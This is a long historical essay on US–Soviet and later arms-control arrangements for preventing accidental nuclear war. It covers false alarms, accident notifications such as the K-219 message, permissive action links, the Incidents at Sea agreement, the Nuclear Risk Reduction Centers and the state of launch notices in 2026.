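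Podvig thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The first alarm that night apparently reached the General Staff automatically, but so had alarms on earlier occasions, and he finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Even if they had been, the next step was a preliminary command that would only have opened the channels for a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. His argument is persuasive, although it relies on officers following the procedure under pressure.

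This false alarm fits Article 3 better than any other. A warning satellite had detected something its operators could not at first explain, and relations between the two countries were extremely tense. Podvig mentions no message to Washington, and no evidence of one has surfaced. The incident became known through a retired Soviet general's memoirs in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

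It is hard to say when Moscow would have sent a notice. In the first minutes, Moscow would have had to tell the Americans that its satellites were indicating an American attack, which could have alarmed Washington too. Once Petrov's judgment had been passed up the chain of command, the risk of war was over, and arguably so was the duty to report it. A notice the next day would have been safe, but it would have revealed that a warning system in service for nine months could mistake an effect of the light for missiles.

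### K-219, the case in which Moscow did tell Washington

On 3 October 1986, leaking fuel caused an explosion in a missile tube aboard the Soviet submarine K-219, north-east of Bermuda. According to the National Security Archive (2016), it carried about thirty nuclear warheads. Three men died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after shutting down the reactors by hand. The crew surfaced and tried for three days to save the boat. A Soviet ship took it in tow, but the line broke, and the submarine sank on 6 October in water 5.5 kilometres deep.

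Gorbachev sent President Reagan a message while the submarine was still afloat. The National Security Archive says that the Soviets informed Washington immediately, on 3 October, but evidence from the time points to 4 October. Reagan recorded the news under that date in *Diary Entry* (1986) and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986), the message came two hours before TASS announced the fire and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan sent his regrets for the deaths and offered help. Neither he nor the newspaper recorded how the message was sent, so we can't assume it went over the hotline.

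The 1971 agreement may not have required Gorbachev's message. Article 2 required notification only if a nuclear detonation was possible, and Gorbachev wrote that there was no danger of one. By the Soviet Union's own account, then, he volunteered the information, perhaps under Article 5, which allowed either side to do so.

Gorbachev's motives were mostly political. Reagan's guess about Chernobyl was a good one, because Soviet secrecy after the nuclear power station exploded in April 1986 had badly damaged the country's reputation. Gorbachev was also due to meet Reagan in Iceland on 11 October. The Soviet navy could hardly have hidden a burning submarine in waters that American aircraft patrolled. In September 1977 the navy had an accident that was easier to hide, when a nuclear-armed missile caught fire and exploded as a crew loaded it onto a submarine in Kamchatka. The warhead landed undamaged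 in the water, and the navy recovered it. The Soviet Union is not known to have notified the United States of that accident.

The minutes of the Politburo (1986), the Soviet leadership's main committee, record its discussion of a second notice on the day K-219 sank. Gorbachev told his colleagues that their quick reaction had produced a result and that Reagan had thanked them. He proposed informing the Americans again, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Soviet public. Several members were more worried that the Americans might raise the wreck. To discourage the Americans from trying, Gorbachev suggested saying that the Soviet Union was developing "organizational and technical measures" of its own, the phrase Semenov had used at SALT in 1970.

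The leaders were less frank about contamination. The navy's chief, Admiral Chernavin, ruled out a nuclear explosion but said that conventional explosive in the warheads might go off and scatter plutonium. He also expected corrosion to release some radioactivity on the seabed over a long period, but did not expect it to reach the surface. Gorbachev at first wanted to mention this, then preferred to say that experts were studying the matter, and finally asked for a statement that there was no threat of contamination. Even so, Washington was far better informed than it had been after any earlier Soviet accident of this kind.

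The practice continued after the summit. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* lists a message from Gorbachev to the British prime minister about a nuclear submarine accident near Bear Island, evidently the loss of the *Komsomolets* in April 1989.

### A Norwegian rocket and a letter that went astray

Norway launched a scientific rocket on 25 January 1995 to study the upper atmosphere and the northern lights. It flew for 23 minutes and came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned. A Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula tracked it, and by all indications the system generated an alarm. That afternoon the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down a missile, but it withdrew the story within an hour.

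Norway had tried hard to prevent a false alarm. On 21 December its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three rockets that would be launched between 15 January and 10 February. Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* adds that Norway posted a notice for airmen on an international network and, on the day of the launch, radioed the time and place to shipping and air traffic controllers. A Russian scientist was also at the launch site. According to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path of Missile*, Dag Halvorsen, a Norwegian diplomat in Moscow, said that the Russians had known since December and had no cause for alarm.

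Podvig thinks it most likely that the letter never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any of the more than 600 Norway had launched from the site before, so even a crew that knew about the letter might have expected something smaller. The letter gave the type of rocket and listed the areas where each of its four stages would fall, but it did not mention that this launch would look different on radar. It ended by telling the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether the letter had reached the radar operators. Norway changed its procedures afterwards.

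President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects a Russian president to his commanders in a nuclear emergency. (The "hot line" in the *Moscow Times* headline means this terminal, not the link with Washington.) The claim made the incident famous, but it is doubtful. Podvig reports that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and that there is some evidence that officials only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and seemed pleased to show that his radars worked.

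The 1971 agreement did not bind Norway. If Russian officers really feared an attack, Article 3 required Moscow to tell Washington that it had detected an unidentified object, but no such message is known.

### India, Pakistan and a missile without a warhead

India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement on nuclear weapon accidents in February 2007. Each must immediately notify the other of an accident relating to its nuclear weapons that could cause a nuclear war or radioactive fallout that harms both countries. The fallout condition makes this duty wider than the one in Article 2 of the US–Soviet agreement. The 2007 agreement also names the channels for notification, which include hotlines between the two foreign secretaries and between senior military officers.

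On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead, flew for only minutes and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next evening. On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and in August the Indian air force dismissed three officers.

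The 2007 agreement probably did not apply. Analysts generally identified the missile as a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India deploys with conventional warheads, and it is hard to call the launch of an unarmed one an accident relating to nuclear weapons. The agreement may also have expired, since its 2017 five-year extension ran out in February 2022 unless the two governments had renewed it. A separate 2005 agreement on advance notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

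Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and there is no public evidence that India used either hotline before Pakistan announced the crash. India knew that the missile was unarmed, but the Pakistani officers watching it on radar did not. Whatever the treaty required, a notice would have been most useful during the few minutes the missile was in flight or, failing that, immediately after the crash, but India waited about two days.

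### Why governments kept quiet

Lack of time explains why a government would stay silent during a false alarm, but not why it would stay silent afterward. In November 1979 American officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes, which was too little time for any president to approve and send a useful hotline message. But Washington then had four days to explain the alarm before Brezhnev complained, and two sentences would have been enough.

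Embarrassment is probably a bigger reason that incidents went unreported. American officials worried about how the 1979 false alarm would look to European voters. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that many false alarms and accidents remain unknown because individuals wanted to avoid blame. If a radar station commander conceals a mistake from his superiors, they cannot report it to a foreign government.

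Secrecy about warning systems made it even harder to be frank with the Soviets. When Senator Gary Hart, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited NORAD to ask about the November alarm, the officers briefing him avoided discussing how its computers connected to the wider military command network. If they were that careful with an American senator, they were unlikely to favour telling Moscow how the fault had spread.

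Officials could also fear that a notice would itself cause alarm, a reasonable worry if it was sent in the first few minutes. But the United States had aircraft in the air in November 1979 and bombers with their engines running in June 1980, and the Soviets might have noticed either. If they had, silence would not obviously have been less alarming than a notice. In 1980, reporters asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers could react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. He did not assure them that this would not happen, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

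The Norwegian letter failed because the notice was not passed from the foreign ministry to the radar crew, which belonged to a separate organization. Asking the Russian warning command to confirm that it had received the notice would have revealed the problem weeks before the launch.

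## Did the rivals help each other prevent nuclear accidents?

The United States and the Soviet Union seldom told each other about nuclear accidents. By 1971 the Soviet Union had probably learned the basic idea of the American locks for nuclear weapons, but there is little sign that either side gave the other much more help in preventing accidents during the Cold War. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement did not require such help, since it left each side to decide which safeguards it needed.

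### What worried American officials in 1961

American safeguards were weak when Kennedy took office. On 21 February 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying the problem, briefed Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, he said that when the B-52 broke up near Goldsboro four weeks earlier, lanyards had moved safety devices on one of the falling bombs to the armed position. Stern himself had found a stored weapon with at least one safety device armed. A non-nuclear Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile had launched by accident from a battery where half the missiles carried nuclear warheads. At a depot in New York State, a serviceman had screwed together two parts of a warhead and closed all its circuits.

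Stern also worried about how American crews would interpret an accident. Lincoln Air Force Base was 40 miles from Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha. If a bomb exploded by accident at the airfield next to the headquarters, a bomber commander at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that war had begun, and a hotline message to Moscow would not have stopped him from acting on that belief.

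The weapons in Europe were at least as badly guarded. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described two fighter-bombers, apparently in an allied air force, armed with nuclear weapons and ready to take off within five minutes. One American serviceman inside the fence had custody of both weapons, while an American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' room. Some bases relied on separate American and allied keys, but Stern recalled that a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

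The two-person rule addresses part of this problem by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. A second person who understands the work must be close enough to notice a wrong move. The rule guards against one careless or disturbed person, but it is much weaker against two people acting together or a whole unit that believes the war has started.

### A number that someone else holds

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO installations at the end of 1960 and recommended electronic devices to improve control of nuclear weapons. After reading the committee's report, Kennedy halted the spread of nuclear weapons to the allies, and engineers began work on the devices, called permissive action links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use.

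On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes Wiesner's explanation of the equipment. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get electromechanical locks, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. On bombs that were hard to refit, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett missile's very small size and possible deployment near the front made it one of the easiest weapons to steal, but Wiesner had no lock to offer for it.

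Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty:

| Purpose | What he expected of the 1962 locks |
|---|---|
| Stop one mentally ill person | "Probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | He left this question out of his review |
| Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or battle | The locks would deter them |
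| Stop a group or foreign power that had seized a weapon | Full protection would require the weapon to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it |

The first locks in service had five-digit combinations, according to Bellovin's *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*. If all 100,000 combinations were possible, a thief who tried one every ten seconds would need about six days on average to find the right one. Newer locks take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong tries. Someone with ten tries at a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

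Wiesner answered the military's worry about readiness by pointing out that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock. In an emergency, headquarters could even release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore both the old readiness and the old lack of control. An outsider who knew that a weapon had a lock would therefore not know how many people could open it. War on the Rocks similarly argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited nuclear strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow.

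The order also covered less than Moscow might have wished. It applied to the European theatre and not to missiles and bombers based in the United States, although some airborne bombers already needed part of the "go" signal to make their weapons work. According to Bellovin (2004), the original motive for the locks was control over America's own allies. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported Kennedy's decision but worried about fitting locks to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them.

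Even the smallest installation programme Wiesner considered, which included the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, would not have been finished until June 1963. That is probably why Kennedy had to rely on personal instructions to the Jupiter commanders during the Cuban crisis.

### Fire and impact

A code lock does little to protect a bomb in a burning aircraft, where heat or a stray current could set it off without anyone touching the controls. Modern designs enclose the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier against heat, shock and electricity. A switch called a strong link keeps the firing circuit disconnected until the arming system operates it. Another component, called a weak link, fails early in a fire or crash and disables the circuit.

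The design works only if the weak link fails before the strong link. Once the weak link has failed, the circuit stays dead even if the fire later melts the switch closed. The strong link should also need a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft had pulled lanyards much as a deliberate drop would have.

### What Washington hoped Moscow would learn

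The United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). "Designs" may be too strong a word. Wiesner's memorandum on the equipment was secret, and once the Soviets understood that a weapon could require a code held elsewhere, their own nuclear engineers could work out the rest without a circuit diagram.

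American officials doubted that whatever the Soviets had learned by the mid-1960s had reached their leaders. *Letter From the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)* proposed offering Moscow an exchange of information on how each side controlled its nuclear weapons. Llewellyn Thompson, who later advised Johnson during the Six-Day War, wrote the letter to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. The Soviets had been complaining loudly about American weapons stationed with allied forces. Thompson considered the complaints propaganda but thought the top Soviet leaders might not know how extensive the American controls were.

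He expected the Soviets to refuse but wanted to make the offer anyway. A refusal would embarrass them, and the United States could still describe its own controls if it wished. The offer might also lead Soviet leaders to study the American procedures and perhaps "to review and to tighten their own arrangements". This modest hope was sensible because it did not depend on the Soviets admitting anything.

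Thompson wanted to talk about presidential control in general and leave out the weapons held with allies, partly so as not to suggest that Washington distrusted those allies. He also thought the exchange could avoid aspects of American custody that "might be unconvincing to the Russians", probably meaning arrangements like the lone serviceman inside the fence. It is unclear whether the government ever made the offer.

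The Air Force was hesitant to explain its safeguards even to the American public. In 1963 and 1964 it made an unclassified film, *SAC Command Post*, to show how difficult it would be to launch its bombers without authority. Films such as *Dr. Strangelove* had given audiences the opposite impression. The National Security Archive says that the Air Force never used its film publicly, for reasons that remain puzzling.

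### What is known of Soviet controls

Much less is known about Soviet safeguards, and some of the best evidence concerns communications. In Podvig's account, no launch order could pass without a preliminary command, which gave the leadership a barrier against unauthorized launch whatever locks the individual weapons had. The Soviets need not have copied this idea from the Americans, since any government that feared its own officers might have devised something similar.

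Neither the missile explosion in Kamchatka in 1977 nor the fire aboard K-219 in 1986 caused a nuclear detonation. This is some evidence that the warheads were safe, but two accidents are too few to show how they would have behaved in a different fire. Soviet discipline also lapsed at times, as the false alarm of January 1978 showed.

### Would a safer enemy be less dangerous?

The United States had a selfish reason to want better locks on Soviet nuclear weapons. Helping might have required little more than describing the American locks, if that was enough to prompt Soviet engineers to build their own.

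But a government that trusts its weapons more may also deploy more of them, or keep them closer to firing. A lock that halved the yearly chance of any one weapon going off without authority would reduce the overall danger only if the government kept fewer than twice as many such weapons ready as before. Kennedy's policy combined safety with deployment. He had halted the spread of weapons to the allies, but his order on locks provided for weapons still "to be dispersed". Rizzuto and Kelly (2018) describe an earlier State Department paper that praised a similar "interlock" because a weapon could stay untriggered yet be available for immediate use by whoever had the key.

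A Soviet general could also reasonably have wondered whether the Americans recommended central control because it would make his forces easier to paralyse. A crew cannot fire a locked weapon without the code, and Stern had warned Acheson that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top American command centres before anyone gave an order. A general who feared such an attack might have handed out the codes in advance or prepared to launch on warning, and either step would have undone much of the benefit of the advice.

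Sharing technical details is also riskier for weapon locks than for the hotline. The two governments could share the hotline's cipher machine because all its secrecy lay in the key tape. But a thief can take a weapon apart and look for a way around its lock. Detailed drawings might help him, and might also show the other side which weapons had weak protection.

### When can rivals share safety technology?

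In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared successful and failed American efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to those involving China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that the outcome depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

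The locks of the early 1960s fit this account well. The United States could explain the principle without inspecting a Soviet weapon or opening one of its own. Strong links and weak links are harder to share, because they have to work with the rest of the warhead and fail in the right order. To help with them, an engineer would need to know how the other side's weapon was built, and that side would have good reason to keep this secret.

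After the Soviet Union dissolved, American and Russian laboratories worked together directly on the security of nuclear weapons and materials. This supports Ding's argument that difficult technical work needs close contact between specialists. It is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals, because the political relationship had changed greatly. Trust between scientists and better relations between governments developed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate with only a handful of cases.

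The Chinese case suggests that contact between specialists was not enough. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn, while the United States was far ahead. Such an imbalance gives the weaker side a strong reason to cooperate, but the stronger side risks giving away more secrets. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organization that works on nuclear risks, later reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

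RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the locks. It agrees that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but warns that helping a rival with safety may also advance its capabilities. It suggests that talks on managing risks or reporting incidents may be safer. Such talks would avoid the worst of this problem, although the American and Soviet record on reporting incidents was also poor.

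Experts have kept up some contact without their governments. On 28 and 29 July 2026, Chinese and American specialists met at the centre outside Beijing to discuss new risks to nuclear security. They could compare methods and get to know one another, but they had no authority to exchange weapon design secrets.

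## How were the arrangements extended to ships, missile tests and computer networks?

Washington and Moscow usually did not trust each other enough to help with safety technology, but rules of conduct and routine notices required much less trust. Between 1972 and 1988, the two governments signed four more agreements meant to prevent an unintended war. The most useful ones dealt with ordinary events, such as a warship on exercise or a missile test, which the Hotline and the 1971 agreement covered poorly or not at all.

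### Rules for ships and aircraft at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed guns at each other, while aircraft flew low over their decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1971 agreement did not cover such encounters, although many of the ships carried nuclear weapons.

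The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and according to FAS the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, explains that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they stuck to practical questions and avoided political attention. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

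Under the agreement, ships operating near each other must keep well clear, and a ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Captains must use agreed signals to communicate their manoeuvres. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at those ships' bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.

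The agreement gives no minimum distance in metres. The negotiators left that question to a committee, and the two navies never adopted a figure. A fixed distance would have made breaches easier to prove, but it would also have limited the close surveillance that both navies wanted to continue.

Each side must also give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to FAS, reports of incidents go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. In a May 1973 protocol, both sides extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's non-military ships.

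The annual review went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier and new incidents at sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea that April. The Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days, then two more incidents by 26 April. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

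The best evidence that the reviews changed behaviour comes from John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary. He told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had complained. Lehman was praising an arrangement that his own service ran, but his account of changes on both sides is more convincing than a general statement that relations had improved. A count of incidents before and after 1972 would be harder to interpret, since the agreement gave both navies a new reason to record them.

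The rules have not stopped deliberate provocation. On 12 April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The pilots almost certainly knew that the agreement forbade such flying. But the annual meetings gave the Americans a place to raise the incident, and the U.S. Navy lists Russian intercepts of its aircraft among the incidents that delegations discuss. The two navies held one of these meetings in Moscow in July 2018.

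Other governments evidently thought the model worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements with Moscow to prevent incidents at sea.

### The 1973 promise to consult

The 1971 agreement covered accidents and unexplained events, but a political crisis could also lead to nuclear war. On 22 June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. The two countries had to consult urgently and try to avert nuclear war if relations between them, or between either of them and a third country, seemed to risk it. They also promised not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or other countries where this might endanger peace.

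Moscow originally wanted the two powers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Washington could not accept that, because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet attack. A joint promise would also have alarmed China, much like the earlier Soviet idea of acting together against "provocative attack". The Americans spent about a year weakening the proposal. Kissinger, who led the effort, wrote in his memoirs that the result was rather banal and only marginally useful.

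His low opinion seems fair. The agreement set up no new channel or procedure for consulting, and each government could decide for itself whether a crisis was dangerous enough to require consultation. The two governments did consult during the October war four months later, but despite the agreement, Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt and the United States put its forces on alert.

### A permanent office for routine messages

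In 1983 a working group led by US Senators John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, and Sam Nunn proposed centres that would watch day and night for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, explain that the senators wanted the two sides to use these centres to stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism and to discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces.

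Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that opened on 1 April 1988 did much less than the senators had proposed. CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the Soviets narrowed the plan by turning down wider uses, such as notices of military exercises, and insisting on keeping to nuclear matters. Some American commentators suspected instead that the Reagan administration had shrunk the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations.

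The American Center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They had their own fax link over two satellite circuits, with the same kind of equipment as the hotline. Each side writes in its own language. At the American end, officers on duty around the clock translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies that need them.

According to the State Department's introduction to the 1987 agreement on the Centers, the hotline is for heads of government, while the Centers exchange the notices that treaties call for and have no role in managing crises. This separation was practical because only the president, or somebody he had designated, could release a hotline message, and the Centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, about five a day. A notice through the Centers follows an agreed format, so an officer can send it without asking a superior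 each time. Keeping routine notices off the hotline also meant that a message on it would still signal something serious.

A permanent office also addresses the problem with Norway's 1995 letter, which reached the Russian foreign ministry but apparently not the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the warning would have reached the crews if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian Center. This is plausible because the Center belongs to the same ministry as the radars, although somebody there would still have had to pass the warning on.

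The Centers had to carry advance notices of missile launches under the 1971 agreement and the Incidents at Sea agreement, but not the most urgent messages, which concerned accidents with nuclear weapons or unidentified objects on warning systems. Those still went over the hotline, so an official who wanted to report a false alarm had to involve the head of government. A separate clause allowed either side to send other messages through the Centers as a display of goodwill.

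On 11 September 2001, the United States used the Centers' freedom to send other messages. After that morning's terrorist attacks, it raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in October 1973, and wanted Moscow to know why. According to Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, the plane that hit the Pentagon had cut the normal military link with Russia. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, therefore sent word through the Center that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

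Nobody can know how Russian commanders would have read the alert without the message. The attacks were on television around the world, and President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, so Moscow would probably have guessed the reason. But the message took little effort to send, and it worked because operators at both ends were already on duty and used to writing to each other.

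### Notice of every long-range missile test

The 1971 agreement required notice only of missile launches that would leave a country's territory in the direction of the other party, which left a large gap. The Incidents at Sea agreement filled a little of it by requiring a state to publish a warning if its missile was going to land in international waters, because this endangered shipping. But Russian Life notes that the warning only had to mark the area as dangerous and did not have to mention a missile. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, would have required notice of all multiple launches of intercontinental missiles, but it left out submarine-launched missiles and the United States never ratified it.

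On 31 May 1988 the two governments agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was going. The notice, sent through the Centers, must include the planned date, launch area and impact area. Soviet tests that ended in Kamchatka now needed notice, and presumably so did launches like the one that caused the American alarm of March 1980.

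The negotiators protected military secrets by keeping the notices vague. A state launching from a submarine has to name only a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, which reveals very little about the submarine's position. The state also chooses how large an impact area to declare. A notice remains valid for four days from the planned launch date, and the state doesn't have to report a cancellation or a postponement within that period. A radar crew may therefore wait four days for a missile that is never launched, but this is a much smaller problem than detecting one it did not expect.

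The 1988 agreement was also easier to check than the duty to report accidents. The other side's satellites will probably see a long-range missile launch, so a failure to give notice is easy to detect. The same method would not have worked for accidents, because they are unplanned and not reliably visible.

Later treaties added far more traffic. New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, also required notices about the movement and status of missiles, launchers and bombers. The American Center's own figures, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce, show how much of this information it exchanged with Russia:

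| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, argues strongly for the Centers, but she and Zhukov concede that the number of messages does not prove that the risk of war fell. The figures do show that two hostile governments can keep up a routine obligation for years, even through 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

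### From missiles to computer networks

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the Centers to ask about cyber incidents that seemed to come from the other country's territory. They also arranged for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical information about malicious software, and for a direct telephone line between a White House official and a member of the Russian Security Council's staff. They wanted to prevent the kind of mistake people feared in 1963, in which one government takes an accident or a criminal's work for an attack by the other.

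Computer intrusions fitted the Centers less well than missile tests did. A government that plans to launch a missile can announce it beforehand. An intrusion into a computer network usually comes to light when the victim discovers it, often months later, and the victim may be unsure who was responsible. A message about an intrusion is therefore either a question or an accusation. The government that receives it can deny involvement, and has a strong motive to do so if the intruders were its own spies.

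The traffic was correspondingly light. According to American figures, the United States exchanged a combined 26 cyber messages with Russia and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional body to which both countries belong, from 2017 to 2022. In the same years the United States and Russia exchanged almost 13,000 notices under New START.

The Obama administration reportedly sent the best-known cyber message over the Centers' link on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, warning Moscow to stop interfering. American officials later told reporters that the message also said international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. Some news reports called the channel the "red phone", wrongly suggesting that it was the leaders' hotline.

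The message put the American position in writing, through an official channel that the Russian government could not dismiss as rumour. It probably contained little that was new to Moscow, because Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September and American intelligence agencies had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. American officials later said they had seen no tampering with the vote count, but it is impossible to tell whether the warning contributed to that. Stolen e-mails from the Democratic campaign kept appearing until the election, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

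The two sides had set up the link to clear up misunderstandings, but by October 2016 the Americans were trying to deter an operation they believed was deliberate. Deterrence depends much more on the threat behind a message than on the link used to send it.

### What still works in 2026

The war in Ukraine sharply reduced the traffic. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and by March Russia had stopped sending the treaty's notices. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping that Russia would resume. Late that year, American officials told Hammer that Russian notices would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The remaining traffic was mostly notices of ballistic missile launches, along with test messages every two hours.

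In a January 2025 report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States could still watch Russian bases by satellite, but without inspections and notices the State Department could not be sure.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump praised the idea, but Washington never formally replied. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said two days before the treaty expired that "no answer is also an answer," according to Ynet's *Last nuclear safeguard collapses as final US-Russia arms limits set to expire*.

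On the day New START ended, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) quoted a Russian military analyst who wanted the launch notices to continue and described them as a duty under New START. But the 1988 agreement requires them independently of that treaty. It has no expiry date, and a government must give 12 months' notice to leave.

The launch notices seem to have continued. When Russia tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile in May 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the United States and other countries had received warning, according to Dziennik.pl's *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego*. On 22 August the Russian foreign ministry said that it sent such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках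 ракет* (2026) reported. Both statements are Russian, but Washington could easily have contradicted them if they were false.

| Arrangement | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hotline between the leaders | Peskov said in November 2024 that a secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use at the time |
| Link between the Centers | Both ends had staff and tested it every two hours in late 2023 |
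| Notices of ballistic missile launches | Continuing in August 2026, according to Russia |
| New START notices | Russia stopped in March 2023 and the United States in June; the treaty has expired |
| Notices under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | None after 2019, when that treaty ended |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Still in force in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine |
| Talks on strategic stability | The United States broke them off after the invasion |

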